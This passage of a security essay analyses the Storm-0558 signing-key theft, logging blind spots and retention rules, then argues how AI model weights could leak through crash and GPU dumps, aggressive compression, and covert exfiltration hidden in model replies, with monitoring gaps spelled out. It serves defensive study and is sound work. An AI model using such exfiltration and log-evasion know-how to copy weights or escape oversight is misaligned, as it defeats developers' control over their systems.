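Computer logs can fail in the same ways. An *unrecorded event* is one that no system logged when it happened. A *deleted log* recorded the event but was later removed, usually because its retention period had run out, though an intruder can also erase entries. An *unmarked file* appears in a surviving log of its movements, but nothing in that log shows that the file held a secret. Each is a logging blind spot, a way for a secret to leave that the available logs cannot show.

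Someone has to switch on the right logging beforehand to record an event that would otherwise be missed. Longer retention keeps logs from being deleted too soon. Neither step shows what was in an unmarked file, so someone still has to find out.

### One dump, from crash to download

In this hypothetical example, a signing program crashes with a key in its memory, and every precaution then fails. Microsoft has not published which logging tools its signing environment used, so the tools named below come from ordinary Windows and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

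The last log entry that mentions the key may date from before the crash. When the program started, perhaps weeks earlier, it requested the key from the key store, which would have recorded a legitimate read if it logs requests. When the program crashes, Windows adds an "Application Error" entry, number 1000, to the machine's application log, with the program's name, the time and the type of fault. The crash handler writes a dump that contains the key, in a file named, say, signer.exe.4312.dmp, where 4312 is the process ID. The dump copies the key from the program's memory without a request to the key store, so even a perfect log of key requests has no entry for the copy.

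Next, a script uploads the dump to shared storage. Azure's storage service logs this as PutBlob, with the file's name, only if an administrator has turned on that logging. On a Windows file server, the nearest equivalent is event 4663, "An attempt was made to access an object", which administrators also have to enable for the folders they want to monitor.

The dump then has to move from the signing environment to the debugging environment. A transfer tool may log the file's name, and a firewall may record that one address sent six gigabytes to another. If the rules require approval, there will also be a request with the requester's name and reason. Only credential scanning checks the file's contents, and it misses the key and may log the file as clean.

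Finally, an engineer downloads the dump to look for the fault. Azure can log this as a GetBlob operation under the engineer's account. A month later, an intruder who controls that account downloads the dump too, and the new log entry has the same operation, file name and account. The time or IP address might look unusual, but the address will look normal if the intruder is working through the engineer's laptop.

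An investigator with all of these entries would know much of the history of signer.exe.4312.dmp, but would have little reason to pick it out from the other dumps engineers downloaded that year. To learn that it had contained the key, she would need the file itself, which she could search for the key's primes.

Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* advised organisations to keep an inventory of the places where they collect and store crash dumps, and to restrict access to them. Wiz was relying on Microsoft's September 2023 account of the theft, but the advice is sound whether or not that account is true. With an inventory, investigators at least know which files might have held a secret. Logging a hash of each dump would also help them recognise a copy under another name.

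### What Microsoft's explanation covers

In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that it didn't have "logs with specific evidence" of the group taking the key "due to log retention policies". The natural reading is that its systems logged such events and later deleted the entries on schedule. Deletion is the only one of the three blind spots that Microsoft's statement directly supports. It is also plausible, because the group had broken in through an engineer's account about two years earlier.

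But the sentence concerns only the last step of the supposed theft, the removal of the key from the debugging environment. Microsoft did not explain why it had no log of the key leaving the signing environment, if that is what happened. Nobody can check whether a deleted log held the evidence. Microsoft could have learned from old settings that its systems logged downloads in 2021, but not that they had logged this one.

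The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft lacked "the logs or other forensic data" to determine how or when the group stole the key. That would be true with any of the three blind spots, so the finding does not settle the matter either.

Microsoft's March 2024 addendum makes it harder to rule out an unrecorded event. If the rules did not prohibit taking crash dumps out of the signing environment, an engineer could have taken one out without asking anyone, leaving no request on file. The key may also have left by a route that ordinary logs do not cover, such as an intruder reading it from the memory of a running program.

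The file that held the key may also not have been marked as containing one, so a log entry for it could have survived and looked like any other. According to the September account, Microsoft's staff had believed that the dump contained no keys, and in March the company admitted that its scanning had limitations. A system may also delete the log of an unmarked file. Even if Microsoft found an old backup of its 2021 logs, the backup might therefore not show how the key left.

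### How far back the logs would have had to reach

If the problem was that Microsoft deleted its logs, the table shows how much longer it would have had to keep them. It gives the oldest entry that would have survived under various retention periods if Microsoft had stopped deleting logs on 26 June 2023, the day it discovered that the group was signing tokens with the 2016 key. The third column covers the months in which the group controlled the engineer's account. The theft may have happened then, but nobody has established that it did.

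| Retention period | Oldest surviving entry | Would cover April to August 2021? | Would cover 2016 to 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 27 May 2023 | No | No |
| 6 months | 26 December 2022 | No | No |
| 1 year | 26 June 2022 | No | No |
| 2 years | 26 June 2021 | Only from 26 June | No |
| 30 months | 26 December 2020 | Yes | Only the last six days |
| 10 years | 26 June 2013 | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft based its start date for the email intrusion on a standard 30-day log retention period, and the Board proposed that customers' logs be kept for at least six months. Both periods are far too short to reach back to when the key is thought to have been stolen. Microsoft has not published how long it kept the logs of its signing and debugging systems.

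Keeping logs for two years would have covered only 67 of the 153 days from the start of April to the end of August 2021. If the group took the key in May of that year, the log entry recording the theft would have been deleted about a month before anyone had reason to look for it. Two-year logs would still have been well worth having, because they would have covered any theft after late June 2021. If they were complete and showed nothing suspicious, Microsoft could have concentrated on earlier dates.

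The calculation also assumes that someone suspended deletion at once. Otherwise, a two-year log loses its oldest day with each day of the investigation. By 6 September 2023, when Microsoft published its crash dump account, such a log would have gone back only to 6 September 2021 and would no longer have covered any of the earlier break-in.

The key's certificate is dated 5 April 2016, so Microsoft would have needed more than seven years and two months of logs to cover the key's entire life. Few general-purpose retention rules are that long, which is a good reason to base the retention period on the key's lifetime.

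### Recommendation 5

The Board did this in the fifth of its recommendations, which it addressed to all cloud providers and justified by Microsoft's inability to determine how and when the group stole the key. It asked providers to do the following:

- Review their logging and investigative capabilities around identity systems, and around any other system whose compromise could open up a whole environment, such as one that holds root keys (the keys on which trust in other keys rests).
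- Collect enough evidence to detect the removal of such data, including a log of all access to these systems and to any private keys stored in them.
- Analyse the logs continuously for unauthorised activity by insiders or outsiders.
- Keep the logs for as long as the key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. For some high-value types of log, at least ten years may be appropriate.

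Under this rule, a provider cannot delete the oldest log entries about a key while the key still works. If Microsoft had followed it, every entry since 2016 should have been available in June 2023.

That depends on when the two years start. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. If they started then, it could have deleted the logs in March 2023, three months before the discovery. The Board's word "expiration" could lead to a similar mistake, because the certificate published with the key expired on 4 April 2021, according to Wiz. Counting from that date would have allowed deletion on 4 April 2023, also before the discovery. Microsoft also regarded the key as inactive by then, so an administrator who read "active use" literally could have decided that it was over too.

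A thief can use a key for as long as services accept it, even if its certificate has expired or its owner planned to retire it earlier. The count should therefore start when the provider revokes the key and services stop accepting it.

The Board was right to recommend continuous analysis of logs as well as their retention, because retained logs help only after somebody has discovered a problem, and Microsoft learned of this one from a customer. Continuous analysis might raise an alarm if a machine outside the signing environment requested a signing key, or if a signing server sent several gigabytes to the corporate network. But if engineers moved crash dumps out every week, one more would not look unusual, so the recommendation works better for a provider that has already made such transfers rare.

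### Microsoft's two-year rule

Microsoft adopted the simpler goal of keeping security logs for at least two years and making six months of the relevant ones accessible. Microsoft's chart of how its security programme responds to the Board's recommendations lists the goal as keeping 100% of security logs for those two years.

According to its *September 2024 progress report* (2024), Microsoft was managing the audit logs of its identity infrastructure centrally and keeping them for two years. It said these logs included all security audit events "throughout the lifecycle of current signing keys". It was also rotating its main token signing keys automatically.

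Keeping logs for a flat two years is adequate only for keys with short lives. If a company replaces a key after a month, the log entry from the key's first day lasts until 23 months after the key is retired, which is almost what the Board asked for. But if rotation stops and the key stays valid for three years, the company will have deleted the entries from the key's first year while the key still works. This is a realistic worry because Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys in 2021. A rule that counted the retention period from revocation would protect the logs even if rotation failed again.

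Microsoft's latest coverage figures are from November 2025. It reported that it was centrally tracking more than 98% of its production infrastructure, that more than 72% of its services fully complied with its standard log format, and that six of seven major log categories met the minimum retention standards. It did not name the seventh category. The summary of its next report, *Securing our future* (2026), gives no newer retention figure, though the number of automatic detections had risen from more than 250 to more than 350.

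These numbers suggest real progress, but they measure something broader than the Board's recommendation. A company can track a server and keep its logs for two years even if the server never records who copies a crash dump. None of the figures shows how often a log entry is created when someone accesses a signing key or a file leaves the signing environment.

### The cost of keeping logs for years

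The US government has shortened the time federal agencies must keep logs. A 2021 rule required them to keep logs, including Microsoft audit logs, for 30 months in all, as Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* explains. The White House withdrew that rule on 22 May 2026. The new memo, the Office of Management and Budget's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), says that keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

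Elastic, which sells software for storing and searching logs, also mentions high storage costs, along with tools that did not work together and inconsistent formats that slowed investigations. The last two problems were not about money, but they matter because a log is of limited use if nobody can search it together with the others.

The new one-year minimum would not have helped with the 2016 key, because a year of logs at the time of discovery would have gone back only to June 2022. The memo also requires agencies to collect logs from which they can determine how an attacker got in, but a year of logs will not be enough if the intruder arrived two years earlier and left no later traces. However, the minimum applies to logs in general. The memo tells agencies to prioritise by risk, and it directs CISA to write guidance that emphasises high-value systems and recommends keeping logs longer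 than the minimum.

Cost is a weak objection to keeping a log of who reads a signing key. If a thousand servers each read a key once a day and each entry takes up a kilobyte, the log grows by a megabyte a day, or less than four gigabytes in ten years. The objection is stronger for the other logs the Board wanted, which cover all access to the systems that hold the keys, because they are much larger. But they are also the logs that might show a dump leaving. A provider could reasonably keep these larger logs in full for two years, and keep a short record of every file that left the signing environment for as long as it keeps the key logs.

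Keeping logs for ten years also raises a fair privacy concern. Mostly programs read a signing key, but a log of engineers' downloads records what people did at work. Logs can also pick up sensitive data by accident, and the Office of Management and Budget told CISA to include guidance on preventing agencies' logs from capturing or exposing data unlawfully. An intruder who stole old logs could learn which machines hold keys and which engineers can reach them. These are good reasons to encrypt the logs and restrict who can read them, but they don't seem strong enough to justify deleting the history of a key that can still open other people's email.

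### Events that leave no entry

Keeping logs longer does not help if no system recorded the event. A more recent flaw in Microsoft's identity system shows how much an intruder could have done without creating a log entry. In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema describes how he found the flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2025-55241, which he reported to Microsoft on 14 July 2025.

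Some Microsoft services need to act for a user when they communicate with one another. Exchange, for example, would obtain an *actor token*, which was valid for 24 hours and could not be revoked. It then wrapped the actor token in an outer token that named the user. The outer token was unsigned, so anyone with a suitable actor token could name any user.

This should have worked only within one organisation, but Azure AD Graph, an older interface for reading and changing an organisation's directory of users, did not properly check which organisation the actor token came from. Mollema took an actor token from his own test organisation and put the identifier of a different one in the outer token. He expected a refusal but got an error about a user who did not exist, which suggested that the interface had accepted the token. When he supplied the number of a real user, it returned the data. These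 numbers ran in sequence, and he estimated that an attacker could guess one in minutes to hours. The attacker could then look up an administrator and impersonate them to gain full control of the organisation's accounts.

Hardly any of this would have been logged. Microsoft's systems did not log when they issued an actor token, and any entry would have been in the logs of the attacker's organisation. The attacker would have made the outer token on their own computer, so Microsoft would not have logged that either. Azure AD Graph did not log reads, except in a very limited preview that, as far as Mollema knew, no customer was using. An intruder could therefore have copied personal details, security settings and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops without leaving a trace in the victim's logs.

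Changing the directory, for instance by adding an account, usually did produce an audit entry, which showed the administrator's username but the display name of Exchange. Mollema and two colleagues used this mismatch to write a search that customers could run on their own logs. SecurityWeek's statement that he could have compromised almost any organisation without leaving a trace is therefore right for reading the directory but too strong for altering it.

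Microsoft released a fix worldwide on 17 July, three days after the report, and in August it blocked the way Mollema had obtained his actor tokens. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity 10 out of 10. As part of that score, it classes working attack code as unproven, although CISA's later addition to the record lists a proof of concept. According to Mollema, Microsoft's internal monitoring had detected no abuse.

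The two accounts are compatible, because Microsoft can hold records that its customers never see, as the Commerce Department found in 2023. But Microsoft's finding is only as reliable as those records, and Mollema does not report what they covered or how far back they went. Microsoft correctly said in its notice of 4 September that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve", but a customer who wanted to know whether anyone had read its directory before 17 July could not have found out from its own logs, however long it had kept them.

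## How model weights in memory could be copied into a dump

An AI developer can log every reading of the files that hold a model's weights and still lose the weights through a different file. The argument for this has the same shape as Microsoft's crash dump theory, but it doesn't depend on that theory being true of the 2016 key. It has four steps:

1. While a model is in use, its weights lie in memory in readable form.
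2. A failure or a debugging tool can write that memory to a file.
3. The new file has its own name, permissions and logs, separate from those of the stored weights.
4. A log of access to the stored weights may therefore not show that the copy exists, or who has read it.

The conclusion is only that model weights could be copied into a dump, not that any developer has made such a copy. Engineers can test the three premises on ordinary machines. All three hold in general, but many common settings would keep the weights out of a dump.

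### Where the weights are during use

A model's weights are stored as files, which a careful developer encrypts. When a server starts the model, a program reads the files, decrypts them and loads the weights into host memory, the working memory attached to the server's main processor. It then copies them to the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and normally frees the host copy. The weights stay on the GPUs for as long as the model serves users, which may be weeks. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so several GPUs each hold part of the weights.

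A GPU needs the actual value of a weight to multiply by it, so encrypting the stored files does not protect the copy in use. Confidential computing can protect that copy, but on a server without it, the weights are unencrypted in memory.

Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Psychiatry* that investigators can rebuild a model from a full copy of a machine's memory. They wanted to help with cases such as a crash involving a self-driving car whose model had kept learning on the road and so no longer matched any stored file. They ran 30 models, covering several designs and three versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most popular toolkits for building models. Within two minutes after each model ran, they copied the machine's entire main memory and then, separately, its GPU memory.

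The AiP program searched main memory for the object that represents the model and followed its pointers to the weights on the GPU. It recovered every weight of all 30 models, and the rebuilt models had the same accuracy as the originals. One PyTorch model took 95 seconds, while the same design in TensorFlow took about four hours.

This is good evidence that weights in memory can be read and used. But the largest of these models had about 95 million weights, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as a trillion-weight model, and each ran on a machine with one GPU. AiP also needed copies of both GPU memory and main memory, because the GPU stores weights one after another without marking where each layer begins and ends, and that information was in main memory. A thief with only the GPU's memory would have to work out the boundaries some other way, which would be easier for someone who knew the model's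 design.

A later tool from the same line of research recovers more. According to a summary of *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, 2026), it extracts both the weights and the code that runs the model from dumps of main and GPU memory, but relies on a library of known base models.

### Which dumps would include the weights

According to the Linux kernel documentation, a program's core dump includes *anonymous* memory by default, which is memory the program has filled itself. It leaves out *file-backed* memory, which mirrors a file on disk. Weights that a program reads into a buffer are in anonymous memory, so a crash while they are there would put them in the dump. The default dump omits them if the program instead maps the file, which lets the operating system fetch parts of it as needed. A program can also exclude chosen memory from any dump, an option described in Debian's *core.5*.

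In either case, the host copy usually exists only while the model is loading. After that the weights are on the GPUs, and Linux never includes device memory, such as a graphics card's frame buffer, in an ordinary core dump. This is the biggest weakness in the argument. If a model-serving program crashed the way Microsoft once thought its signing system had, its dump would by default contain few or no weights.

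GPU memory is copied to a file only if someone turns on a separate kind of dump. NVIDIA documents this feature for its GPUs in *Coredump Attributes Control API*. It is off by default, but once it is on, the dump includes every region of memory that the driver can reach, unless configured otherwise. In *CUDA Core Dump*, Kaichao You (2025) explains how engineers use it on vLLM, a program for running language models. When a calculation on the GPU tries to use an invalid memory address, the hardware raises an exception. The driver then writes the GPU's state to a file and stops the program. The file shows which calculation failed, which is otherwise hard to find because error messages often point to the wrong place.

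For a large model, a full dump of this sort would take up hundreds of gigabytes, which You considers impractical. The article therefore recommends settings that skip the GPU's memory and keep only the details of the fault. The feature also slows the GPU down, so the article advises against turning it on in production and suggests waiting until engineers can reproduce the fault reliably. Some failures, including hardware faults and running out of GPU memory, produce no GPU dump.

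If engineers follow this advice, no weights reach a file. But dumps save everything by default, so the weights could be copied if an engineer turns dumps on and forgets to limit them. This would probably happen on a test machine, where people may be less careful. They would have a reason to load the real weights there if a fault appeared only with the real model.

An engineer can also request a GPU dump without a crash. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* describes how to do this when a program has stopped responding, again with settings that leave out the memory.

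| Type of file | Weights in host memory | Weights in GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linux core dump of one program, default settings | Included if the program read them into a buffer, omitted if it mapped the file | Omitted |
| Complete dump of the machine's main memory | Included if still there | Omitted |
| Snapshot of a virtual machine | Included if still there | Omitted, unless the software also saves the GPU's memory |
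| NVIDIA GPU dump, default contents | Omitted, but a host core dump may accompany it | Included |
| NVIDIA GPU dump with the settings recommended for vLLM | Omitted, but a host core dump may accompany it | Omitted |

Copies of the weights can remain in memory after the model has loaded, for example in freed memory that nothing has overwritten. The operating system also often keeps recently read files in memory in case a program needs them again. Some servers permanently keep part of a model in host memory because their GPUs can't hold all of it.

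### What a log of the stored weights would show

Suppose a server called gpu14 loads a model on 3 March. The storage system logs that the server's account read the weights, which is routine. On 20 March an engineer looking for a fault restarts the model with GPU dumps turned on and forgets to exclude memory from them. The storage system logs a second routine read. An hour later process 7731 fails, and the driver writes a file called core.cuda.gpu14.7731.

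That is NVIDIA's default naming pattern, and it refers to neither the model nor its weights. As with a signing program's dump, the system that stores the original has no record of the new file, and only logs for the dump's folder could show a later download. The folder's permissions also apply to the dump. You's advice is to send dumps to permanent storage, because a program often runs in a temporary container that the system deletes after a failure, along with any dump inside it. That is sensible for debugging, but it leaves the copy in storage after the failure is over.

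*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, proposes five levels of security for AI developers. At the lowest level, a developer controls access to sensitive assets and keeps an access log, but that log may not record the dump. At the next level, the developer also keeps the weights in a small number of monitored systems and tracks copies across its network. Tracking could catch a dump, but not if it only matches the names or checksums of the original files, because the dump is a new file with different contents.

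A GPU dump would be easier to find than a dump containing a signing key, because a file of more than a hundred gigabytes stands out in a folder listing and may fill the disk. The developer could also search the file for a short run of known weights, if the search allowed for any rounding or rearranging of the numbers during loading.

### A kilobyte and a terabyte

The comparison with the 2016 key is weakest on size. A 2,048-bit private RSA key takes up about 1.2 kilobytes in its usual stored form. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, more than 800 million times as much.

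| | 2,048-bit RSA private key | One trillion weights at one byte each |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1.2 kilobytes | 1 terabyte, or 125 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs |
| Time to send at 100 megabits per second | About 0.1 milliseconds | About 22 hours |
| Time to send at 10 gigabits per second | About 1 microsecond | About 13 minutes |
| Smallest useful part | One prime, 128 bytes | Unknown, possibly nearly all of it |

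The times assume that nothing else is using the line. At the slower speed, transferring the weights takes 80,000 seconds, which is 8 trillion bits divided by 100 million bits per second.

A signing key is small enough to end up in a dump of almost any size without anyone noticing. Dumping a terabyte of model weights takes time, delays the model's restart and costs money in storage, so engineers have practical reasons to leave the weights out even if they never think about theft. RAND assumes that the size of large models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent.

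This objection is strong against an accidental leak but weaker against a patient spy. A 22-hour transfer would fit into a weekend, and Storm-0558 stayed in some mailboxes for weeks. In Microsoft's theory, the company itself moved the dump out of the protected network. An AI developer's engineers could do the same with a GPU dump in minutes over a fast internal connection. The thief would still have to get the file out of the less protected network, but limits on outgoing data may be looser there than on the servers that run the model.

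The theft of weights would be worse in one respect. Microsoft could block the stolen key and search for its signature, but a developer can't block stolen weights. A thief who runs them on his own machines also adds nothing to the developer's logs, so the developer may only have a chance to record the copying and removal.

### What compression changes

A thief could compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far someone could shrink a model if it did not have to work while compressed. Developers often compress models to a half or a quarter of their original size, but they need the smaller version to run quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy and spend time repairing it afterwards.

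The researchers divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They then did the same with the remaining error, up to four times. To repair the model after decompression, they trained it on about a billion tokens (pieces of words), around 0.01% of the text used to train the original.

On Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the method reduced each weight to an average of 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. After repair training, the compressed model lost only 1.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model that started from random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the abilities came from the stolen weights.

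The reduction is smaller for the trillion-weight model in the table because its developer has already halved its size by using one byte per weight. At 1.15 bits per weight, the model would shrink from a terabyte to about 144 gigabytes, and the transfer would take a little over three hours instead of 22.

It is uncertain whether the method works as well on the largest models. Brown and colleagues found signs that bigger models compress better, and suggest that Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, might compress to 0.1 bits per weight. But they based that estimate on how far the compressed weights differ from the originals, not on whether the repaired model can still answer questions.

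They also modelled a thief who has broken into a server and hides the weights in the model's ordinary replies to fake user accounts. The number of days this takes is

*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*),

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits that each user receives per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts in use each day, and *s* is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the developer has the same chance *p* of noticing on each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

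In an invented example, a thief can smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day, and the developer has a 1% chance per day of noticing. An uncompressed terabyte takes 100 days, and the thief has about a 37% chance of finishing undetected. Compressed to 144 gigabytes, it takes just over 14 days, and the chance rises to about 87%. Compression therefore helps the thief most where the developer has limited outgoing traffic, because it leaves less time for someone to notice.

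The model assumes that the thief can already read the weights on the server, so it only partly applies to a dump that engineers have moved elsewhere. To compress a dump, the thief would first have to find the layers in it and then run a long calculation on a machine inside the developer's network. The developer could log this extra activity.

### How much a partial dump is worth

A thief who has the public half of a signing key needs only one of its two primes to calculate the rest. Training sets each of a model's weights separately, so no public information allows anyone to calculate the weights missing from a partial copy.

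A dump could easily contain only part of the model. Serving programs commonly run a separate process for each GPU, and NVIDIA's default dump file name includes the process number. If one process out of eight failed and wrote a full dump, the file would contain about an eighth of the model. That would be either a slice of every layer or a few complete layers, depending on how the developer had divided the work, and neither would be enough to run the model.

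Brown and colleagues assume, reasonably but without testing it, that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole. RAND (2024) treats it as an open question whether a portion of the weights would be useful to a thief. Someone with seven eighths of a model might be able to train a replacement for the rest, but nobody seems to have measured how expensive that would be.

Dumps from different GPUs, each holding part of the model, could also be combined, even if they were made on different days, because the weights of a model in service do not change between updates. When eight GPUs hang waiting for one another, an engineer has good reason to request dumps from all of them at once. By default, these dumps would together contain the complete model, but the recommended settings would exclude the weights.

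### Training checkpoints

Developers also save weights to files on purpose. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and machines fail during that time, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint it can resume from. Like dumps, checkpoints are extra copies of what was in memory, but they differ from dumps in ways that matter for security.

A checkpoint is complete and labelled, in a format that standard software can load. It may be larger than the finished model because it often includes values needed only for training. Developers choose its name and location in advance, so they can protect it and log access to it from the start. A dump appears unplanned, under a name the driver chose, and anyone who wants the model has to reconstruct it from the dump's contents.

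Old checkpoints on poorly protected disks are more useful to a thief than dumps that contain weights, and probably much more common. A developer with limited time should therefore look for forgotten checkpoints first. But training programs write checkpoints deliberately, so a leaked checkpoint would not be evidence that dumps leak weights.

### RAND's category of additional copies

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal weights, one of which is "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". These may be deliberate copies, such as backups or a research team's local copies, that the security team has overlooked or not protected well enough. They may also be accidental leftovers, such as old checkpoints. RAND does not mention crash dumps, but a forgotten dump with weights in it would fit the description. In one of RAND's examples, which is close to Microsoft's theory, attackers found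 backups of Uber's user data in a less secure environment outside production.

The RAND study also estimates how likely different attackers are to succeed by each method. For additional copies, it puts the chance at 20–40% for amateurs and individual professional hackers, and at 40–60% for criminal syndicates and insiders. The chance is above 80% for the two strongest groups, which are mainly state-backed attackers. The weaker of these two is roughly equivalent to a hundred specialists working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million.

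These figures are rough averages of expert opinion, not counts of actual thefts. The assumed victim is an average technology company with only widely available security, and a leading AI developer should be harder to steal from. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if more steps are needed. The score covers every kind of extra copy, so the figure for memory dumps alone would be lower, perhaps much lower.

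RAND lists Storm-0558 among supply chain attacks, under services and equipment that an organisation uses, and says only that the attackers obtained a key. On this view, an AI developer is in the State Department's position rather than Microsoft's, because it relies on another company's identity system and can lose data when that company loses a key. This lesson is better supported than the one about dumps, because investigators have established how the group used the key.

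The framework remains in use. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend it to the techniques behind AI models and say their work builds on the 2024 levels for weights without replacing them. They consider weights easier to protect than techniques because a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while techniques are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. A memory dump would be an exception, since it puts weights outside those servers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes facilities designed to meet the highest of the five levels.

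### An analogy without a precedent

No leading model's weights are publicly known to have leaked through a memory dump. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites Meta's language model, which appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND attributes neither leak to a memory dump.

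Nobody has shown that the 2016 key was ever in a dump, so anyone who cites it as a warning about weights is comparing one possibility with another. The technical argument therefore rests on NVIDIA's and Linux's documentation and the experiments with AiP, which support the claim that a badly configured GPU dump would contain usable weights. They don't show how often developers create such dumps or move them to places where a thief could read them.

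Weights can also leak from memory without creating a dump that anyone could find later. In January 2024, researchers revealed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read another's GPU memory on the same machine. RAND notes that the exposed data might include weights.

### Credentials in a small dump

The 2016 key case applies more directly to the small secrets that protect weights. A server that loads encrypted weights needs a password, token or key to get them from storage and decrypt them. These secrets are in host memory, at least for a time, and are small enough for an ordinary core dump to include under default settings. In the Volkswagen leak, for example, the dump held keys to the storage, not the car data itself.

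The objections about size and GPU memory don't apply here. A dump of a few megabytes could be enough, and engineers would have no practical reason to keep it on the server. The thief would still have to download a terabyte of weights, but would get them from the storage system, where they are complete and ready to load.

The logs would also differ, because a thief who used a stolen credential would read the weights directly from storage, and the storage system would log the access. The entry would show the server's own account, as it would if the model had restarted, so an investigator could recognise the theft only if the address or time was unusual, or if no server had restarted that day.

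## Protecting keys and weights in memory, and the records this leaves

Microsoft has adopted equipment to protect its signing keys, and an AI developer can use the same kind to protect the credentials that unlock stored weights. The weights are too large for this equipment and need other measures. In both cases, an outsider can judge the protection only from records that the owner keeps and is willing to show.

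### Microsoft's repairs

In November 2023 Microsoft announced a plan to move its signing keys into hardware security modules (HSMs), which are built not to release them. The plan combined HSMs with confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts a program's memory to keep the machine's operator and other software from reading it. According to SecurityWeek, the keys would then be encrypted during computation as well as in storage and in transit.

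Microsoft dealt with storage first. In September 2024, it said its consumer and enterprise identity systems now generated, stored and automatically rotated their token signing keys in Azure's HSM service, TechTarget reported. In April 2025, Microsoft wrote that it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and was moving the enterprise one. It said the changes helped against the methods "that we suspect the actor used", so nearly two years after the intrusion it still only suspected what those methods were.

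The table gives the latest status that Microsoft has published for each repair.

| Repair | Latest published status |
|---|---|
| Signing keys generated, stored and rotated in HSMs | Complete for the public and US government clouds, September 2024 |
| Consumer signing service in confidential virtual machines | Complete, April 2025 |
| Enterprise signing machines in confidential virtual machines | About 95%, November 2025 |
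| Microsoft's applications check enterprise tokens with one standard library | More than 94% of tokens, November 2025 |
| Tokens checked against a record of issue | "High coverage for critical tokens", no figure |
| Narrower scope for each key | In place for many types of key, no figure |
| Crash dumps kept inside production | A rule, announced in March 2024, no figure |

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the security programme's objectives as having met their targets, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. Its summary gives no newer figure for the signing machines.

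Automatic rotation is probably the most valuable of these repairs, since it helps however a key is stolen. The 95% figure is harder to interpret, because if all the signing machines use the same key, a thief could still steal it from any one of the remaining 5%. Microsoft has not published how many machines there are or whether they share keys.

It is also unclear where signing takes place. If the HSM made every signature itself, the private key would never enter the signing service's memory, and encrypting that memory would do little to protect the key. Microsoft says the HSM service generates, stores and rotates keys, but doesn't say whether it signs with them. This omission and the plan to keep keys encrypted during computation suggest that the signing service still receives a working copy. That design would be defensible, since the Cyber Safety Review Board (2024) accepted that traditional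 HSMs may not be practical at some scales, and recommended isolated storage with "minimal key release" as the underlying principle.

If a working copy of a key or a model's weights is in memory, a confidential virtual machine only partly protects it from crash dumps. The machine encrypts its memory against outside access, so an operator who takes a snapshot gets only encrypted data. But the operating system inside has to read the memory normally, and its crash handler can write what it reads to a file. Engineers still have to switch off the handler, clean or encrypt its output, or keep that output in the production environment. Microsoft relies at least partly on the last option, since its debugging process now prohibits taking dump material out of production. The company's progress summaries do not include how often anyone has tried to do so.

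Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had achieved "99.5% detection and remediation of live secrets in code". Its table of objectives describes this as coverage of *detected* sensitive data in code or configuration files, so a binary key in a dump that the scanner overlooked would not lower the percentage.

### Who has checked the repairs

Microsoft is the only source for nearly everything in the table. Its red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, assessed the new signing arrangements, and Microsoft added further protections as a result. That testing is worthwhile, but it is not independent.

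In June 2024 Brad Smith told Congress that Microsoft had invited CISA, on behalf of the Cyber Safety Review Board, to its headquarters for a detailed technical briefing on how it was carrying out the Board's recommendations. That is more than most companies would offer, but in a briefing the company chooses what to show.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended more regular checks. Every year, CISA would confirm with each major cloud provider serving the US government which of the recommended practices the provider was using. CISA would publish the results, including any company's refusal to answer. *Cyber safety board report directs CISA to verify cloud security best practices*, by Inside Cybersecurity (2024), said in May of that year that CISA would take on the yearly checks.

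CISA does not appear to have published any results. It may have done some of the work privately, but a private check would not give customers the comparison between providers that the Board intended.

The agency has also shrunk. Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, reported that around 1,000 staff had left and that a bill from three senior House Democrats would order a review of whether CISA has the people it needs. In November, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the White House had left CISA out of its new group on AI security. Neither article concerns the yearly checks on cloud providers, but an agency that has lost this many people is less likely to start a demanding new programme, particularly since the Board that asked for it no longer has any members.

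The Board also recommended that cloud providers disclose flaws in their services even when customers need take no action, and this has had mixed results. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) reports that providers still do not do so comprehensively. In 2024, Microsoft and Google promised to list such flaws in the public catalogue, but only those the provider itself judges critical. Microsoft counted 1,096 entries from January 2025 to its report that November, 53 of them for cloud flaws that required nothing of customers. Those 53 are an improvement, but outsiders cannot tell how many other flaws went unlisted because Microsoft did not judge them critical.

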